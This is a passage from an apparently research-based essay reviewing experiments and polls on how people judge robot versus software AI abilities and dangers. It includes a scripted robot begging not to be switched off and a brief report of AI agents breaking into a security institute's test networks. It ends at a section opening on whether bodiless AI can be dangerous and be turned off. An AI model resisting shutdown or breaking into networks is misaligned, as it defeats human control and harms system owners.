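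Creativity ratings rose at each stage, as people saw more of the work. The shape of the robot's body made no significant difference, although the researchers had expected it to matter once people could see the robot. A plotter is about as close to a plain metal box as a drawing robot can get, so this result counts against the idea that people overrate a machine because of its looks. The evidence is fairly weak, because a robot arm isn't very humanlike either, and a study of this size could miss a small effect.

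The rise in ratings partly supports the unseen-software hypothesis. If people give a machine more credit when they watch it work, then software, whose work is mostly invisible, may get less credit than it deserves for the same result. Pennanen and colleagues point out that designers already take advantage of this. Some portrait software displays a human hand that appears to paint, and when the program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol, a person placed its stones on a real board. But the experiment did not include a program without a body, and it can't show which ratings were correct because creativity is a matter of taste.

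### Arms, faces and eyes

A robot's looks can affect how intelligent people think it is, even when its advice is no better. In *Does The Design Of A Robot Influence Its Animacy and Perceived Intelligence?*, Bartneck, Kanda and colleagues (2009) asked 62 people recruited from a university in Kyoto to spend eight minutes playing Mastermind, a game of working out a hidden sequence of colours, with a robot's help. Some played with iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a moving face, and the others with Robovie, which is 114 centimetres tall and has arms. Both robots used the same words and got their suggestions from the same software.

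Participants rated Robovie as more intelligent, but the two groups gave similar answers when the researchers asked how intelligent the robot's choices in the game had been. People seem to have judged the advice fairly and still given the larger robot a better overall rating. The two robots were equally good at the game, so if people were rating them on how well they played, at least one of the overall ratings must have been wrong.

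This comparison tests the polished-robot hypothesis directly because the robots had different bodies but the same ability. However, the evidence is weak. A difference this large would occur by chance about three times in a hundred, and the researchers tested ten measures, which made a chance result more likely. The robots also differed in height, arms and face, so it is unclear which feature mattered. iCat's moving face drew more looks but didn't make it seem more intelligent, so making a robot more expressive doesn't necessarily make people overrate its intelligence.

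After the game, participants read that switching the robot off would erase its memory and personality forever, and then had to do it while the robot begged them not to. They hesitated for about the same time with either body, and rated the two about equally lifelike. In an earlier experiment with iCat, people hesitated much longer when the robot had given good advice than when it had given stupid advice. Together, these results suggest that a robot's behaviour can affect how people treat it more than its body does.

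Bartneck and colleagues speculate that Robovie's arms might have seemed dangerous, but say they have no evidence for this. Even if they were right, it would lend little support to the fear-of-bodies hypothesis, which is about how people weigh physical dangers against dangers from software.

Eyes also make a robot seem more capable, at least in pictures. *The presence of robot eyes affects perception of mind* (Dolan, 2026) reports on two experiments by Hietanen, Linnunsalo and Küster with computer-generated images of humanoids. In the first, 200 people gave robots with eyes higher ratings than robots without eyes on abilities such as acting with self-control and feeling fear. In the second, 100 other people sorted pictures and words in a timed task, and were quicker to associate eyes with words such as "autonomous" and "emotional".

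Robots with a screen for a face scored slightly higher than those with a humanlike face, perhaps because people associate screens with advanced technology. A robot may therefore seem capable because it looks human or because it looks high-tech. Dolan quotes Linnunsalo as saying that surprisingly many new humanoids have no eyes, so people may be less inclined to attribute minds to them. The experiments used still images, and believing a robot has self-control is different from believing it can fold a shirt.

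### What small talk does for a robot

*Perceived Robot Capability* (Cha, Dragan and Srinivasa, 2015) asked people directly what they thought a robot could do. Each of 186 online participants watched two of eight videos in which a robot fetched a microwave meal while an actor washed dishes. The robot dropped the meal in half of the videos. The videos also varied in whether the robot stayed silent, warned the actor that it was about to move backwards, chatted about a basketball game, or both warned and chatted. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the robot could do each of 14 physical jobs, such as laundry, lawn work and child care. They did the same for social abilities, such as understanding difficult conversations.

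People rated talking robots 4.74 on average for physical ability and silent ones 4.35, although talking doesn't help a robot fetch a meal. The effects of small talk and warnings depended on whether the robot succeeded.

| What the robot said | Physical rating after it fetched the meal | Physical rating after it dropped the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about its movements | 5.18 | 4.14 |
| Small talk about basketball | 5.59 | 3.93 |

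The chatty robot's score fell by about 1.7 points after it dropped the meal, and the score of the robot that gave warnings fell by about 1.0. Some participants said they had learned about the robot's limitations from the warnings, so they were less surprised when it dropped the meal. Small talk seems to have raised participants' expectations, so they were more disappointed when the robot made the mistake.

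The researchers say that speech led people to see abilities the robot didn't have. They are right about this experiment, because the robot in the videos had the same physical ability whether or not it talked. But outside the laboratory, it may be reasonable to treat good conversation as weak evidence of a better robot. A company that can make a robot talk well may also have spent more on its hands, and by 2026 the same language model could hold a conversation and control a robot arm.

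The overall level of the ratings is better evidence that people overrated the robot. After seeing it fetch one meal, participants leaned towards agreeing that it could do the jobs on the list, with an average rating of 5.30 out of 7. Yet the researchers used videos partly because the robot wasn't reliable enough to fetch the meal in live sessions. Even in February 2026, Epoch AI did not rate robots as past the laboratory stage at any household task it assessed. The participants made the mistake that Brooks describes, inferring general competence from one performance, though the ratings don't show how much they overestimated the robot.

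Dropping the meal lowered the average physical rating to 4.04, close to the middle of the scale. Participants who saw the robot drop it probably judged the robot more accurately than those who saw it succeed. When people start out overrating a robot, seeing it fumble can make their beliefs more accurate, not less accurate as the clumsy-robot hypothesis assumes.

The failure also had no significant effect on ratings of the robot's social abilities, such as understanding a conversation, although it did lower ratings of its ability to do laundry. This counts against the clumsy-robot hypothesis. If a dropped meal doesn't change what people think of the same robot's language skills, it seems unlikely to change what they think of a chatbot. The study may have missed a small effect, though, and the researchers did not ask about proving theorems or writing software.

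Cha and colleagues also compared a robot that took 2.3 minutes to fetch the meal with one that took half as long. They concluded that people noticed the speed but barely changed their view of what the robot could do. However, the average rating rose from 3.66 to 4.00, nearly as much as it rose when the robot talked. Around 20 people took part in the speed experiment and 186 in the speech experiment, so the smaller study was much less likely to detect an effect. The results therefore don't show that people are impressed by a talkative robot but not by a fast one.

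### Telling a person from a language model

A hidden operator can make a robot look more capable than it is. In *AI or Human?*, Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell (2025) tested whether people can tell when a human is controlling a robot. At a laboratory in Barcelona, 34 people talked to IVO, a two-armed robot working as a university concierge, which answered questions about a building and accepted packages. For half of the participants, the language model GPT-4o-mini chose the robot's replies and actions. For the other half, a remote operator did. All the participants knew that either was possible.

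The researchers made the two versions as similar as they could. Both spoke with the same synthetic voice and used the same document about the building. The human operators had to type their replies, so to match them the researchers delayed the model's replies by one second plus about 0.3 seconds per character. A 50-character reply therefore took about 16 seconds.

Each participant had four conversations and made a judgment after each one, for a total of 136 judgments. They were right 71 times, or 52 percent, which is no better than guessing, but they made one kind of error more often than the other.

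| Who controlled the robot | Participant answered "AI" | Participant answered "human" |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 53 | 15 |
| Person | 50 | 18 |

Participants answered "AI" for 78 percent of the conversations with the model and 74 percent of those with a person, so what they saw and heard hardly affected their judgment. When a person was in control, more confident participants were less often right.

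This supports one part of the polished-robot hypothesis, that people tend to credit a machine with work a human is doing. The participants had even been told to consider that a human might be in control, which guests at a product launch may not think of. But the human-controlled version had only two operators, who had to stick to a document and type slowly, so they may have sounded unusually mechanical. Four judgments from the same person are also less informative than judgments from four people.

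The experiment also tested conversation rather than movement. In both versions, the same software drove the robot and extended its arm, and the person or the model only decided when to start it. The results therefore don't show whether people could tell a robot folding laundry by itself from one steered by somebody in a virtual-reality headset. Confusing those two would matter more, because robots are much worse at housework than AI is at conversation. Someone who mistakes an operator's skill for the robot's could badly overrate what it can do alone, while someone who mistakes a person's conversation for an AI's hasn't overrated the AI by much, since it can hold a good conversation by itself.

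### When a robot makes mistakes

People sometimes like a robot better when it gets things wrong. In *Effects of gesture on the perception of psychological anthropomorphism* (2011), Salem, Eyssel and colleagues had a humanoid robot give instructions with or without gestures. People found the gesturing robot more humanlike and likeable and were keener to meet it again. The effect was strongest when some of the gestures didn't match what the robot was saying, perhaps because the mistakes made it seem more like a person. A survey that measured only liking would not have shown that the robot was communicating badly.

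In *Older Adults’ Perceptions of Robots with Differing Intelligence in Social Multi-Robot Interactions*, Giorgi, Rajapakse and colleagues (2025) found a similar split between trust and preference. Older adults played a cognitive game with two robots. One gave accurate answers and corrected the other, which kept making mistakes. Participants trusted the accurate robot more and were more willing to use it. Yet many preferred the robot they found better-looking, or the one whose mistakes seemed human, and some took those mistakes as a sign of intelligence.

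After the game, participants were also more willing to use robots for sensitive purposes such as health care. Their judgment of robots spread from one kind of work to another, as the clumsy-robot hypothesis requires, but it became more favorable instead of less. Watching a robot make repeated mistakes did not put people off robots, at least when a better one was beside it. Giorgi and colleagues designed the session to be enjoyable, which may have helped.

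Mistakes can also damage a robot's reputation without making people less obedient. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015), Salem, Lakatos and colleagues had people interact with a home robot that either worked correctly or made errors. The robot then made some unusual requests. The errors significantly changed what participants thought of the robot, but participants still did what it asked, according to a summary in Robinette, Howard and Wagner's *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2017). As with the books in the trash, obedience may have had little to do with the robot's ability. People in experiments tend to do as they're told, and may assume that someone has checked that the request is harmless.

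The size of a mistake matters, as does the task. In *The impact of peoples personal dispositions and personalities on their trust*, researchers used an interactive storyboard in which a home robot did its tasks correctly or made small or big errors, and people's reactions depended on the size of the errors. *Effects of Task-Dependent Robot Errors on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) describes a pilot study in which trust was higher after a failure at an unrelated task, as the researchers had predicted. This fits the finding that a dropped meal didn't hurt a robot's reputation for conversation, but only nine people took part, and the researchers said the result confirmed their prediction only "timidly".

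Trust and reliance did correlate in a virtual maze. Robinette and colleagues recruited 235 people online for two experiments. Participants had to find their way out of an office-like building, either to earn a cash bonus for being quick or to survive an imaginary emergency. First they chose whether to follow a robot. A good robot reached the exit within 30 seconds, while a bad one either wandered for 90 seconds before finding it or went straight to a corner without an exit and stopped. Participants then chose again before entering a different maze.

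Reported trust fell by 53 percent when the robot performed badly. The correlation between people's reported trust in the robot and their choice to use it was 0.745, where 1 would be a perfect match. The researchers had programmed each robot to perform in the second maze as it had in the first, so people who abandoned a bad guide after one failure had judged it correctly. A strong reaction to a single error can be reasonable, especially when the next task is nearly the same.

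The researchers had first tried other failures, but dropped them because people took too long to notice. When a robot searched everywhere except the place where the exit was, some participants followed it for more than 15 minutes. When a robot got stuck against a wall, participants didn't understand that it had failed. A failure can't lower people's opinion of a machine until they recognise it as a failure. This may be one reason a robot's fall is so memorable, since anyone can see that something has gone wrong, whereas people can go on thinking well of a robot for some time while it drives steadily in the wrong direction.

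### Following a robot in a fire

People behaved very differently in a real building. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment with 42 volunteers, most of them college students, who didn't know its purpose. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led them to a conference room. For some, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. For several others, it stopped and an experimenter said it had broken down. A hidden researcher controlled the robot throughout.

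While the volunteers were in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through. According to Robinette, who led the experiment, all of them followed its directions, no matter how badly it had performed earlier. They began to question it only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

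Overtrust means relying on a system more than its record justifies, and not all of this behaviour clearly qualifies. The hallway was full of smoke, and volunteers could reasonably assume that whoever installed an emergency robot had programmed it with the locations of the exits. The robot had got lost on the way to a meeting room, which was some evidence that it was a bad guide, but a volunteer might have decided that avoiding the smoke mattered more. Following the robot towards a blocked, dark room is harder to justify, so it is better evidence of overtrust.

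Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, concluded that people think robots "know more about the world than they really do". The team also suggested that the robot may have become an authority figure in an emergency. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers considered. Participants may have known they weren't in real danger, followed the robot to be polite, or believed they had to follow it to complete the experiment. Young university students may also trust technology more than other people do. If the volunteers were being polite or realised they weren't in danger, their behaviour is weak evidence of how capable they thought the robot was.

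The robot's physical presence is only one possible explanation for the contrast with the maze. The volunteers shared a building with the robot, while the maze players saw it only on a screen, but the experiments differed in other ways too. The maze players had to decide explicitly whether to use the robot and had time to think about it. The volunteers heard an alarm, saw smoke and found the robot already pointing the way. Many of the maze players were also trying to earn money, which gave them a practical reason to stop using a bad guide.

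Researchers could test these explanations by repeating the fire experiment with a wall screen that made the same earlier mistakes and pointed to the same exit. If people followed the screen just as readily, the problem would be a general willingness to follow official-looking directions in an emergency. If they ignored it and used the door they knew, that would be good evidence that a physical robot encourages overtrust.

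### Comparing judgments with real abilities

Robinette and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 11 research articles, in which a robot's performance was the factor most strongly associated with trust. The correlation was 0.34, so performance accounted for only about 12 percent of the variation. The rest doesn't necessarily mean that people misjudged the robots, because some people are more trusting than others and the studies measured trust in different ways. But looks, speech and context could also explain much of it.

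It is less clear how long that influence lasts. Deng and colleagues note that most of the experiments involved short encounters, in which people have little besides a robot's design to judge it by. A moving mouth suggests that it can talk, and realistic arms suggest that it can handle objects. If it fails to pick something up, people lower their expectations, and the design matters less. Someone who lives with a robot for a month should judge its abilities more accurately than someone who plays a game with it for eight minutes. But most people in 2026 don't live with a humanoid, so their first impressions may last.

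A larger problem is that many of these robots had no abilities of their own for participants to judge. An experimenter in another room controlled the robot in the Mastermind game, and a hidden operator controlled the fire robot. This keeps the robot's behaviour nearly the same for every participant. But a participant who thinks such a robot is clever may be accurately judging the person controlling it, and there is no success rate to compare the rating with.

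A better test is now possible because some companies publish results from many attempts by their current humanoids, as Figure did for its 420 household trials. A researcher could show people one successful trial and ask how many of the 420 they think succeeded. Other participants could get the same information about the trials but watch an animated machine with no head or face make the same movements. If both groups overestimated the number equally, the robot's appearance would not be the cause.

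Cha and colleagues did not measure whether a robot's failure changes people's opinion of AI in general. A study could test this by showing some participants a failed trial and asking them about software too.

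## What the public pictures, notices and fears

*Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (Mathur, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 200 American adults and found that 72.5 percent had never used a robot, while half used a chatbot every day. Those who had never used a robot must get their beliefs about robots mostly from films, news and videos. How far those beliefs shape people's views of AI in general depends partly on whether they think of a robot when they hear "AI".

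### From robots to chatbots

In the late 2010s, many people in Britain associated AI with robots. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) surveyed 1,078 people, weighted to represent the British population, and asked those who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 people who answered, 25 percent mentioned robots. Another 42 percent described computers doing things like learning or making decisions, which the researchers counted as a plausible definition.

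The paper's summary goes further and says that a quarter of respondents "thought it meant robots", but someone can mention robots as an example of AI without believing that all AI is robotic. Roughly a third of the people who had heard of AI gave no description, so the 156 who mentioned robots were only about 14 percent of the whole sample.

By 2026, chatbots had become the type of AI that Americans most often thought of first. In February, for the Pew Research Center report *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 American adults to name "the first type of artificial intelligence (AI) that comes to mind". People answered in their own words, and the researchers sorted the answers into categories.

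| First type of AI that came to mind | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Chatbots | 29% |
| Robots and science fiction | 8% |
| Images and videos | 7% |
| Generative AI and large language models | 6% |
| The internet and technology in general | 4% |
| A negative view of AI | 4% |
| Search engines | 3% |
| Virtual assistants | 2% |
| AI agents | Under 0.5% |
| Driverless cars | Under 0.5% |

The remaining answers fell into smaller categories or "other", and 8 percent gave no answer. Even the 8 percent for robots is probably too high, because it includes people who named films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the AI is a spaceship's computer. About half of all adults gave answers in categories that are clearly software.

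The fall from 25 to 8 percent exaggerates the change, because the surveys took place in different countries and asked different questions. The British survey asked people to describe AI to a friend, so they could mention several things, and a robot is an easy way to explain AI to someone who has never heard of it. Pew asked only for the first thing that came to mind. But the gap is large, and the British survey predates ChatGPT, so some of the change is probably real.

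In a study by Mathur and colleagues, 89 percent of participants said they had interacted with an AI that seemed socially intelligent, meaning roughly that it could read a situation and respond appropriately. Of this group, 173 people (97.2 percent) said the AI was a chatbot and five (2.8 percent) said it was a robot. The question was about what people had met, which isn't necessarily what they picture. The researchers also showed everyone images of chatbots and robots beforehand, and recruited them through a website for paid online studies, whose users may be unusually familiar with software.

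People don't necessarily picture the AI devices in their homes when they think of AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 13 percent of American adults have a vacuum cleaner that uses AI to navigate, such as a Roomba, which is more than the share who thought of robots or science fiction. About a third have a smart speaker, but only 2 percent thought of virtual assistants first.

These results weaken the clumsy-robot hypothesis. If most people hear "AI" and think of ChatGPT, they may see a robot falling over as a story about robots rather than AI. The fall could still affect their view of AI if the news report calls the robot "an AI".

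### Robots in films and the news

Robots dominate stories about AI for reasons that have little to do with the technology. In 2017 and 2018, a Cambridge research centre and the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, held four workshops with more than 150 academics, journalists, policymakers and others. The resulting report, *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, offers three explanations. People think of humans as the most intelligent animals, so they imagine other intelligent beings as humanlike. They also imagine machines doing human jobs, so they give them human shapes. The third explanation is that films need actors, who have bodies.

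Some fictional AIs have no single body. In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), humanity depends on an AI system spread across the world. But film studios prefer to back projects that resemble past successes, and news editors working to a deadline use familiar pictures. According to the report, many British news outlets illustrated articles about AI safety with the Terminator, the killer robot from the 1984 film. In Japan, the usual fictional AI was Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat. Both have bodies but only the Terminator is frightening, so a body alone doesn't make a fictional AI seem dangerous.

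The workshop participants worried that the many humanoids in portrayals of AI would distort public debate. People might overlook biased decisions by software, loss of privacy and fragile computer systems, and lawmakers might regulate the wrong things. This is close to the fear-of-bodies hypothesis. However, the report's evidence was expert discussion, with examples. The report listed a study of recurring images in AI news as research still to be done, so its remark about the Terminator was an observation rather than the result of a count.

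Counting robot pictures would show how common they are, but not whether they change anyone's mind. To test that, researchers would have to give people the same article with different pictures and compare their answers. They would need to ask days later what people think AI can do, because the worry people report just after seeing a metal skull may fade within hours. The worry may also come before the picture, since someone who fears losing control of AI needs some way to imagine it, and the Terminator is a convenient one.

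Few people bring up fiction unprompted. In the British survey, only 14 of the 622 descriptions mentioned it, and two named *The Terminator*. Fiction could still influence people who don't mention it. When the researchers described the idea that AI might make computers more powerful than humans, 44 percent said they had come across it in the media or in conversation. The description referred to computers, so people could recognise the story of an AI takeover without a robot in it.

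An analysis of film subtitles described in the Royal Society's report also suggests that bodies are not central to these stories. Having or losing control was a recurring theme in films about AI, and a film can show loss of control with a computer that refuses to open a door as well as with a robot marching through a ruined city.

### What people recognise as AI

The unseen-software hypothesis assumes that people fail to notice much of what software does. Kennedy, Tyson and Saks (2023) tested part of this in *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*. In December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, they gave 11,004 American adults six multiple-choice questions. One was, "When using email, which of the following uses artificial intelligence (AI)?" The correct answer was sorting messages as spam. The wrong answers were marking an email as read, scheduling one to send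 later, and sorting emails by date. People could also answer "not sure".

| Subject | Correct answer | Right | Wrong | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health products | Fitness trackers that analyse exercise and sleep | 68% | 10% | 22% |
| Customer service | A chatbot that answers questions immediately | 65% | 14% | 20% |
| Online shopping | Recommendations based on past purchases | 64% | 15% | 20% |
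| Devices in the home | A camera that sends an alert about an unrecognised person | 62% | 16% | 21% |
| Playing music | A playlist recommendation | 57% | 22% | 21% |
| Email | Sorting messages as spam | 51% | 22% | 27% |

On average, Americans got 3.7 questions right, and 30 percent got all six. The best-known example was a device that people wear, and the least known was a filter that works out of sight, which fits the hypothesis. Allowing for lucky guesses makes the gap slightly bigger. If people who guess choose at random among four answers, there is one lucky guess for every three wrong ones, so the share who really knew about spam filters was about

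51 − 22/3 ≈ 44 percent

The same calculation gives 65 percent for fitness trackers.

But the questions also differed in how tempting their wrong answers were. Scheduling an email sounds fairly clever, and 13 percent of people chose it. Few people would think that a thermometer under the tongue uses AI. None of the devices is really a robot, either. A fitness tracker, for example, senses the wearer's movements but doesn't move anything itself.

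The scores suggest that general familiarity with technology mattered more than whether each product's AI was visible. If knowing one answer had been unrelated to knowing the others, only about 5 percent of people would have got all six right (0.68 × 0.65 × 0.64 × 0.62 × 0.57 × 0.51). The actual share was six times that, so people who knew one answer tended to know the others. Among people with a postgraduate degree, 53 percent got all six right, compared with 14 percent of those with no education beyond high school.

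In late 2024, a Gallup and Telescope poll found that an estimated 99 percent of Americans had used at least one product with AI, such as a navigation app, in the previous week, according to Axios' *Nearly all Americans use AI, though most dislike it, poll shows* (2025). Brookings' *How are Americans using AI* reports that only 36 percent realised these products used AI.

This is good evidence that people overlook AI in ordinary products, but it doesn't show that they underrate its abilities. A driver who doesn't know that a navigation app uses AI may know exactly how good its directions are. The error would appear only if somebody asked the driver how useful AI is, because the driver would leave out successes they had credited to "the app" or "the phone". This problem doesn't arise with chatbots, because everyone who uses one knows that it is AI.

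### What chatbot users and non-users see

About half of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, according to Gottfried and colleagues. Among those who didn't, 60 percent gave lack of interest as a major reason, and 45 percent said they didn't trust chatbots to give accurate information, also as a major reason. Two-thirds of non-users thought they were unlikely to use one in the next year.

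Some of these people may have tried a chatbot years ago and judged it correctly at the time. Others may know only what they have read. Neither group will learn from their own use how much the software has improved. Dreyfuss and Raux described this problem, in which people who don't use an AI never see the results that would change their minds.

Chatbot users see more of what the software can do, but mostly its easier work. The most common use was searching for information, which 42 percent of all adults did. Among employed adults, 38 percent used chatbots for work tasks, which could range from tidying up an email to writing a program. Only about a quarter of adults used a chatbot daily.

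When they thought of AI, fewer than one American in 200 thought first of agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. Yet this is the kind of AI that broke into the AI Security Institute's test networks later in the year. The change from picturing robots to picturing chatbots may therefore have replaced one misleading image with another. People who picture a chatbot are at least thinking of software, but they may not imagine it working for hours and finding its own way into a company's computers.

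That is some support for the unseen-software hypothesis, but it is indirect, because a person might think of ChatGPT first and still give a good estimate of what agents can do if asked.

### Fears of machines with and without bodies

General polls show that many Americans are worried about AI, but not whether they are thinking of robots. In Pew's February survey, 63 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly. In AP-NORC's October 2026 poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, the figures were 64 and 8 percent. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*. People who fear a robot army could give the same answer to the Quinnipiac question as people who fear an engineered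 virus.

Testing the fear-of-bodies hypothesis requires polls that ask about physical machines and software separately. An early poll supports it. *Self-driving cars or predictive policing* (Rodriguez, 2017) describes a survey for the Royal Society in which people in Britain were more scared of AI in household devices and self-driving cars than of AI that predicts crime or diagnoses disease.

However, people may have had good reasons for this ranking. A self-driving car can kill its passenger, and many respondents probably thought they were more likely to ride in one than to become a police suspect. Diagnosis also has an obvious benefit that might make up for its risks. To isolate the effect of a body, a poll would have to compare a robot and a program that do the same job and could do similar harm.

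Mathur and colleagues came closer to this. They described four services, such as alerting someone when an elderly parent falls, or suggesting a break to someone overwhelmed with work. Each service came in three versions, provided by a chatbot, an autonomous robot or a remotely controlled robot. Participants rated how willing they would be to use each version. They had to assume that every version worked at least as well as an average human, so doubts about ability shouldn't have affected their answers much.

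People's willingness to use a machine depended on both its type and the service it offered. On a scale from 0 to 1, they were most willing to use a chatbot that gave fall alerts (0.71) and least willing to use a remotely controlled robot that suggested breaks (0.43). Because the two also offered different services, the gap can't all be due to the robot's body.

Some of the reluctance was about the person controlling the robot. When asked what a home robot should be allowed to record, participants gave autonomous robots more freedom than remotely controlled ones in every comparison. If the data stayed on the device, 76.5 percent would let an autonomous robot use and store their speech during a conversation. Only 4.5 percent would accept constant video from a remotely controlled robot with the data stored in the cloud. Both robots have bodies, but they differed in who could watch and where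 the recordings went, and software raises the same worries.

When the researchers asked for any concerns in an open question, very few people mentioned bodies.

| Concern about socially intelligent AI | Share of the 200 participants |
|---|---|
| Less human connection | 16.5% |
| Privacy of personal data | 16.5% |
| Relying on AI too much | 14% |
| Manipulation | 10% |
| Wrong answers | 10% |
| Loss of jobs | 9.5% |
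| People overestimating the AI's social understanding | 8% |
| Discomfort with robots' bodies, or physical malfunctions | 2% |

The 2 percent is just four people. This is fairly strong evidence against the fear-of-bodies hypothesis for this group, because everyone in it had just read about robots in their homes and seen pictures of them. But the question was about the social side of AI, which may have steered people towards loneliness and manipulation and away from injuries. More than a third said they had no concerns, so they were also more relaxed than the country as a whole.

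National surveys show a similar pattern. Gottfried and colleagues found that 71 percent of Americans expected AI to make their personal information less secure, and 3 percent expected it to become more secure. Fewer, 40 percent, believed AI would be bad for society. The fear about personal information is a fear about software, so it counts against the claim that people overlook the harm AI can do without a body, at least where the harm is familiar. Pew's question doesn't separate data breaches, which have been in the news for years, from the more recent danger of an AI that discovers new ways into a network.

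Even in 2019, British people were more worried about losing work and company than about weapons. Cave and colleagues asked people to rate eight possible consequences of AI from "concerned" to "excited". About half were concerned that people would rely too much on machines and that AI would replace humans in jobs and relationships, and as many were concerned that people would come to prefer AI to human company. Only 34 percent were concerned about AI providing smarter weapons, the only item that clearly involved dangerous hardware. The wording may have reduced concern, since it presented the weapons as strengthening "our military power".

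Surveys about robots alone can make them seem unusually frightening. Workplace Insight's *The British seem more worried about robots than anybody else* reports on a poll of 18,000 people in nine countries by the technology firm Hexagon. In Britain, 52 percent worried that something might go wrong when they thought about interacting with robots, compared with 42 percent across all nine countries and 29 percent in South Korea. Without the same question about software, these figures can't show that people fear robots more, since someone might worry just as much about a chatbot handling their tax return.

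Britain also came last for direct experience of robots, and the study suggests that this explains the unease. It might, but South Korea differs from Britain in many other ways. Experience with chatbots doesn't seem to have calmed people. American adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older ones to use ChatGPT, yet Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 30 were more likely than older adults to expect AI to harm society.

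In China, people may even think better of a machine for having a body. *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) used software to analyse about a million social media posts about conversational AI from China and the United States. Chinese users tended to describe agents with a voice or a physical body as warmer and more competent. This fits the polished-robot hypothesis better than the idea that people everywhere fear AI with bodies. But the posts were about different products, and those with bodies may have been better, or their makers may have advertised them as friends.

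### Which jobs people expect to lose

Polls about jobs often combine robots and software, although the two threaten different workers. In a 2016 survey for the British Science Association, 60 percent of people thought that "robots or programmes" with AI would lead to fewer jobs within ten years (Robohub, *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings*, 2016). Some of them may have imagined a robot in a car factory, and others a program doing the accounts.

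Cave and colleagues' question about being replaced had a similar problem because it covered jobs, relationships and socialising together, which the researchers later called an oversight. Someone worried only about lonely teenagers would have given the same answer as someone worried only about job losses.

Software now completes many freelance projects to a professional standard, while robots still struggle with housework. People who picture a robot replacing a worker may expect cleaners and builders to lose their jobs before designers and programmers do, though these abilities suggest the opposite. In 2018, a Royal Society report warned that a focus on robots directly replacing people would distort discussion of the future of work.

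It is unclear whether people now make this mistake. Fewer may do so now that the usual picture of AI is a chatbot rather than a robot. A good poll would name particular occupations, ask when people expect AI to do most of the work in each, and ask whether they imagine a robot or a program doing it. The answers would still be hard to judge for accuracy, because employers may keep people on after a machine can do the job, or lay them off before it can.

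### Whether robot pictures cause fear

Cave and colleagues suggested that imagining AI with a body might lead people to worry about "gun-toting killer robots" instead of biased algorithms. If this explained much of the public's dislike of AI, that dislike should be concentrated among people who picture robots. In Pew's February survey, 40 percent of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society, and 8 percent thought of robots or science fiction first. Even if all of the 8 percent were pessimists, at least 32 of the 40 percentage points came from people who first thought of something else.

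This limit applies only to the first thing people thought of, and someone who thinks of ChatGPT first can still fear robots like the Terminator. Even so, the limit makes it hard to argue that pessimism about AI is mainly a fear of robots.

The trend over time also counts against that argument. The British government's tracker survey, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, found that the public became more pessimistic about AI's effect on society as chatbots spread and people's understanding grew. Respondents commonly used words such as "scary" and "worry", much as some had in 2019. If the image of a robot had been the main source of fear, people should have become calmer as they got to know AI as text on a screen.

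Even if a survey found that people who picture robots are more afraid of AI, the picture might not contribute to their fear. In the following made-up example, 100 people distrust new technology and 100 are comfortable with it. Within each group, people who picture a robot are exactly as likely to fear AI as those who don't.

| | Picture a robot first | Picture something else first |
|---|---|---|
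| Distrust technology | 40 people, of whom 24 fear AI (60%) | 60 people, of whom 36 fear AI (60%) |
| Comfortable with technology | 10 people, of whom 2 fear AI (20%) | 90 people, of whom 18 fear AI (20%) |
| Everyone | 50 people, of whom 26 fear AI (52%) | 150 people, of whom 54 fear AI (36%) |

Overall, fear is 16 points more common among people who picture a robot, because distrustful people are more likely both to picture one and to be afraid. Fear could also come first and make people quicker to think of a frightening film.

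In Pew's 2022 survey, people who recognised more uses of AI were less worried about it. Among those who got all six questions right, 31 percent were more concerned than excited, compared with 42 percent of those who got two or fewer right. But in Britain, pessimism increased while understanding was rising, so teaching people about AI may not reassure them. Both findings can be true if education and income make people more knowledgeable and more optimistic, while news about AI makes everyone more pessimistic.

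### Questions with a right answer

These polls can't show whether people overrate or underrate AI, because no respondent had to estimate an ability that somebody has measured. Someone who overrates AI and someone who underrates it could both think it is advancing too quickly. One person may say so because they believe robots will soon patrol the streets, and another because they have read an accurate account of what agents can do.

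Asking about "AI" in general makes this worse. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) criticises research on public attitudes for typically treating AI "as a single entity" instead of asking about particular uses. Support for AI also depends on whose use the question is about. In the study by Mathur and colleagues, people were more glad that a service existed for others than willing to use it themselves, for all 12 combinations of service and machine. A poll that asked only one of these questions would give a misleading idea of how people would answer the other.

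Pollsters could instead ask for numbers. They could describe the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index and ask how many out of 100 the best AI completes as well as a professional (about 41). They could also describe Figure's tests of its humanoids in strangers' homes and ask how many out of 100 attempts at a household chore succeed (about 56). Someone who guessed 10 and 80 would underrate the software by 31 points and overrate the robots by 24. Pollsters could then check whether people who pictured a robot made larger errors than people who pictured a chatbot.

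## Does AI need a body to be dangerous?

According to the fear-of-bodies hypothesis, people overlook the dangers of AI that has no body. This is a mistake only if such AI can do serious harm. There is reason to doubt that it can, since a program has no hands and its owners can turn it off.

### No hands and an off switch

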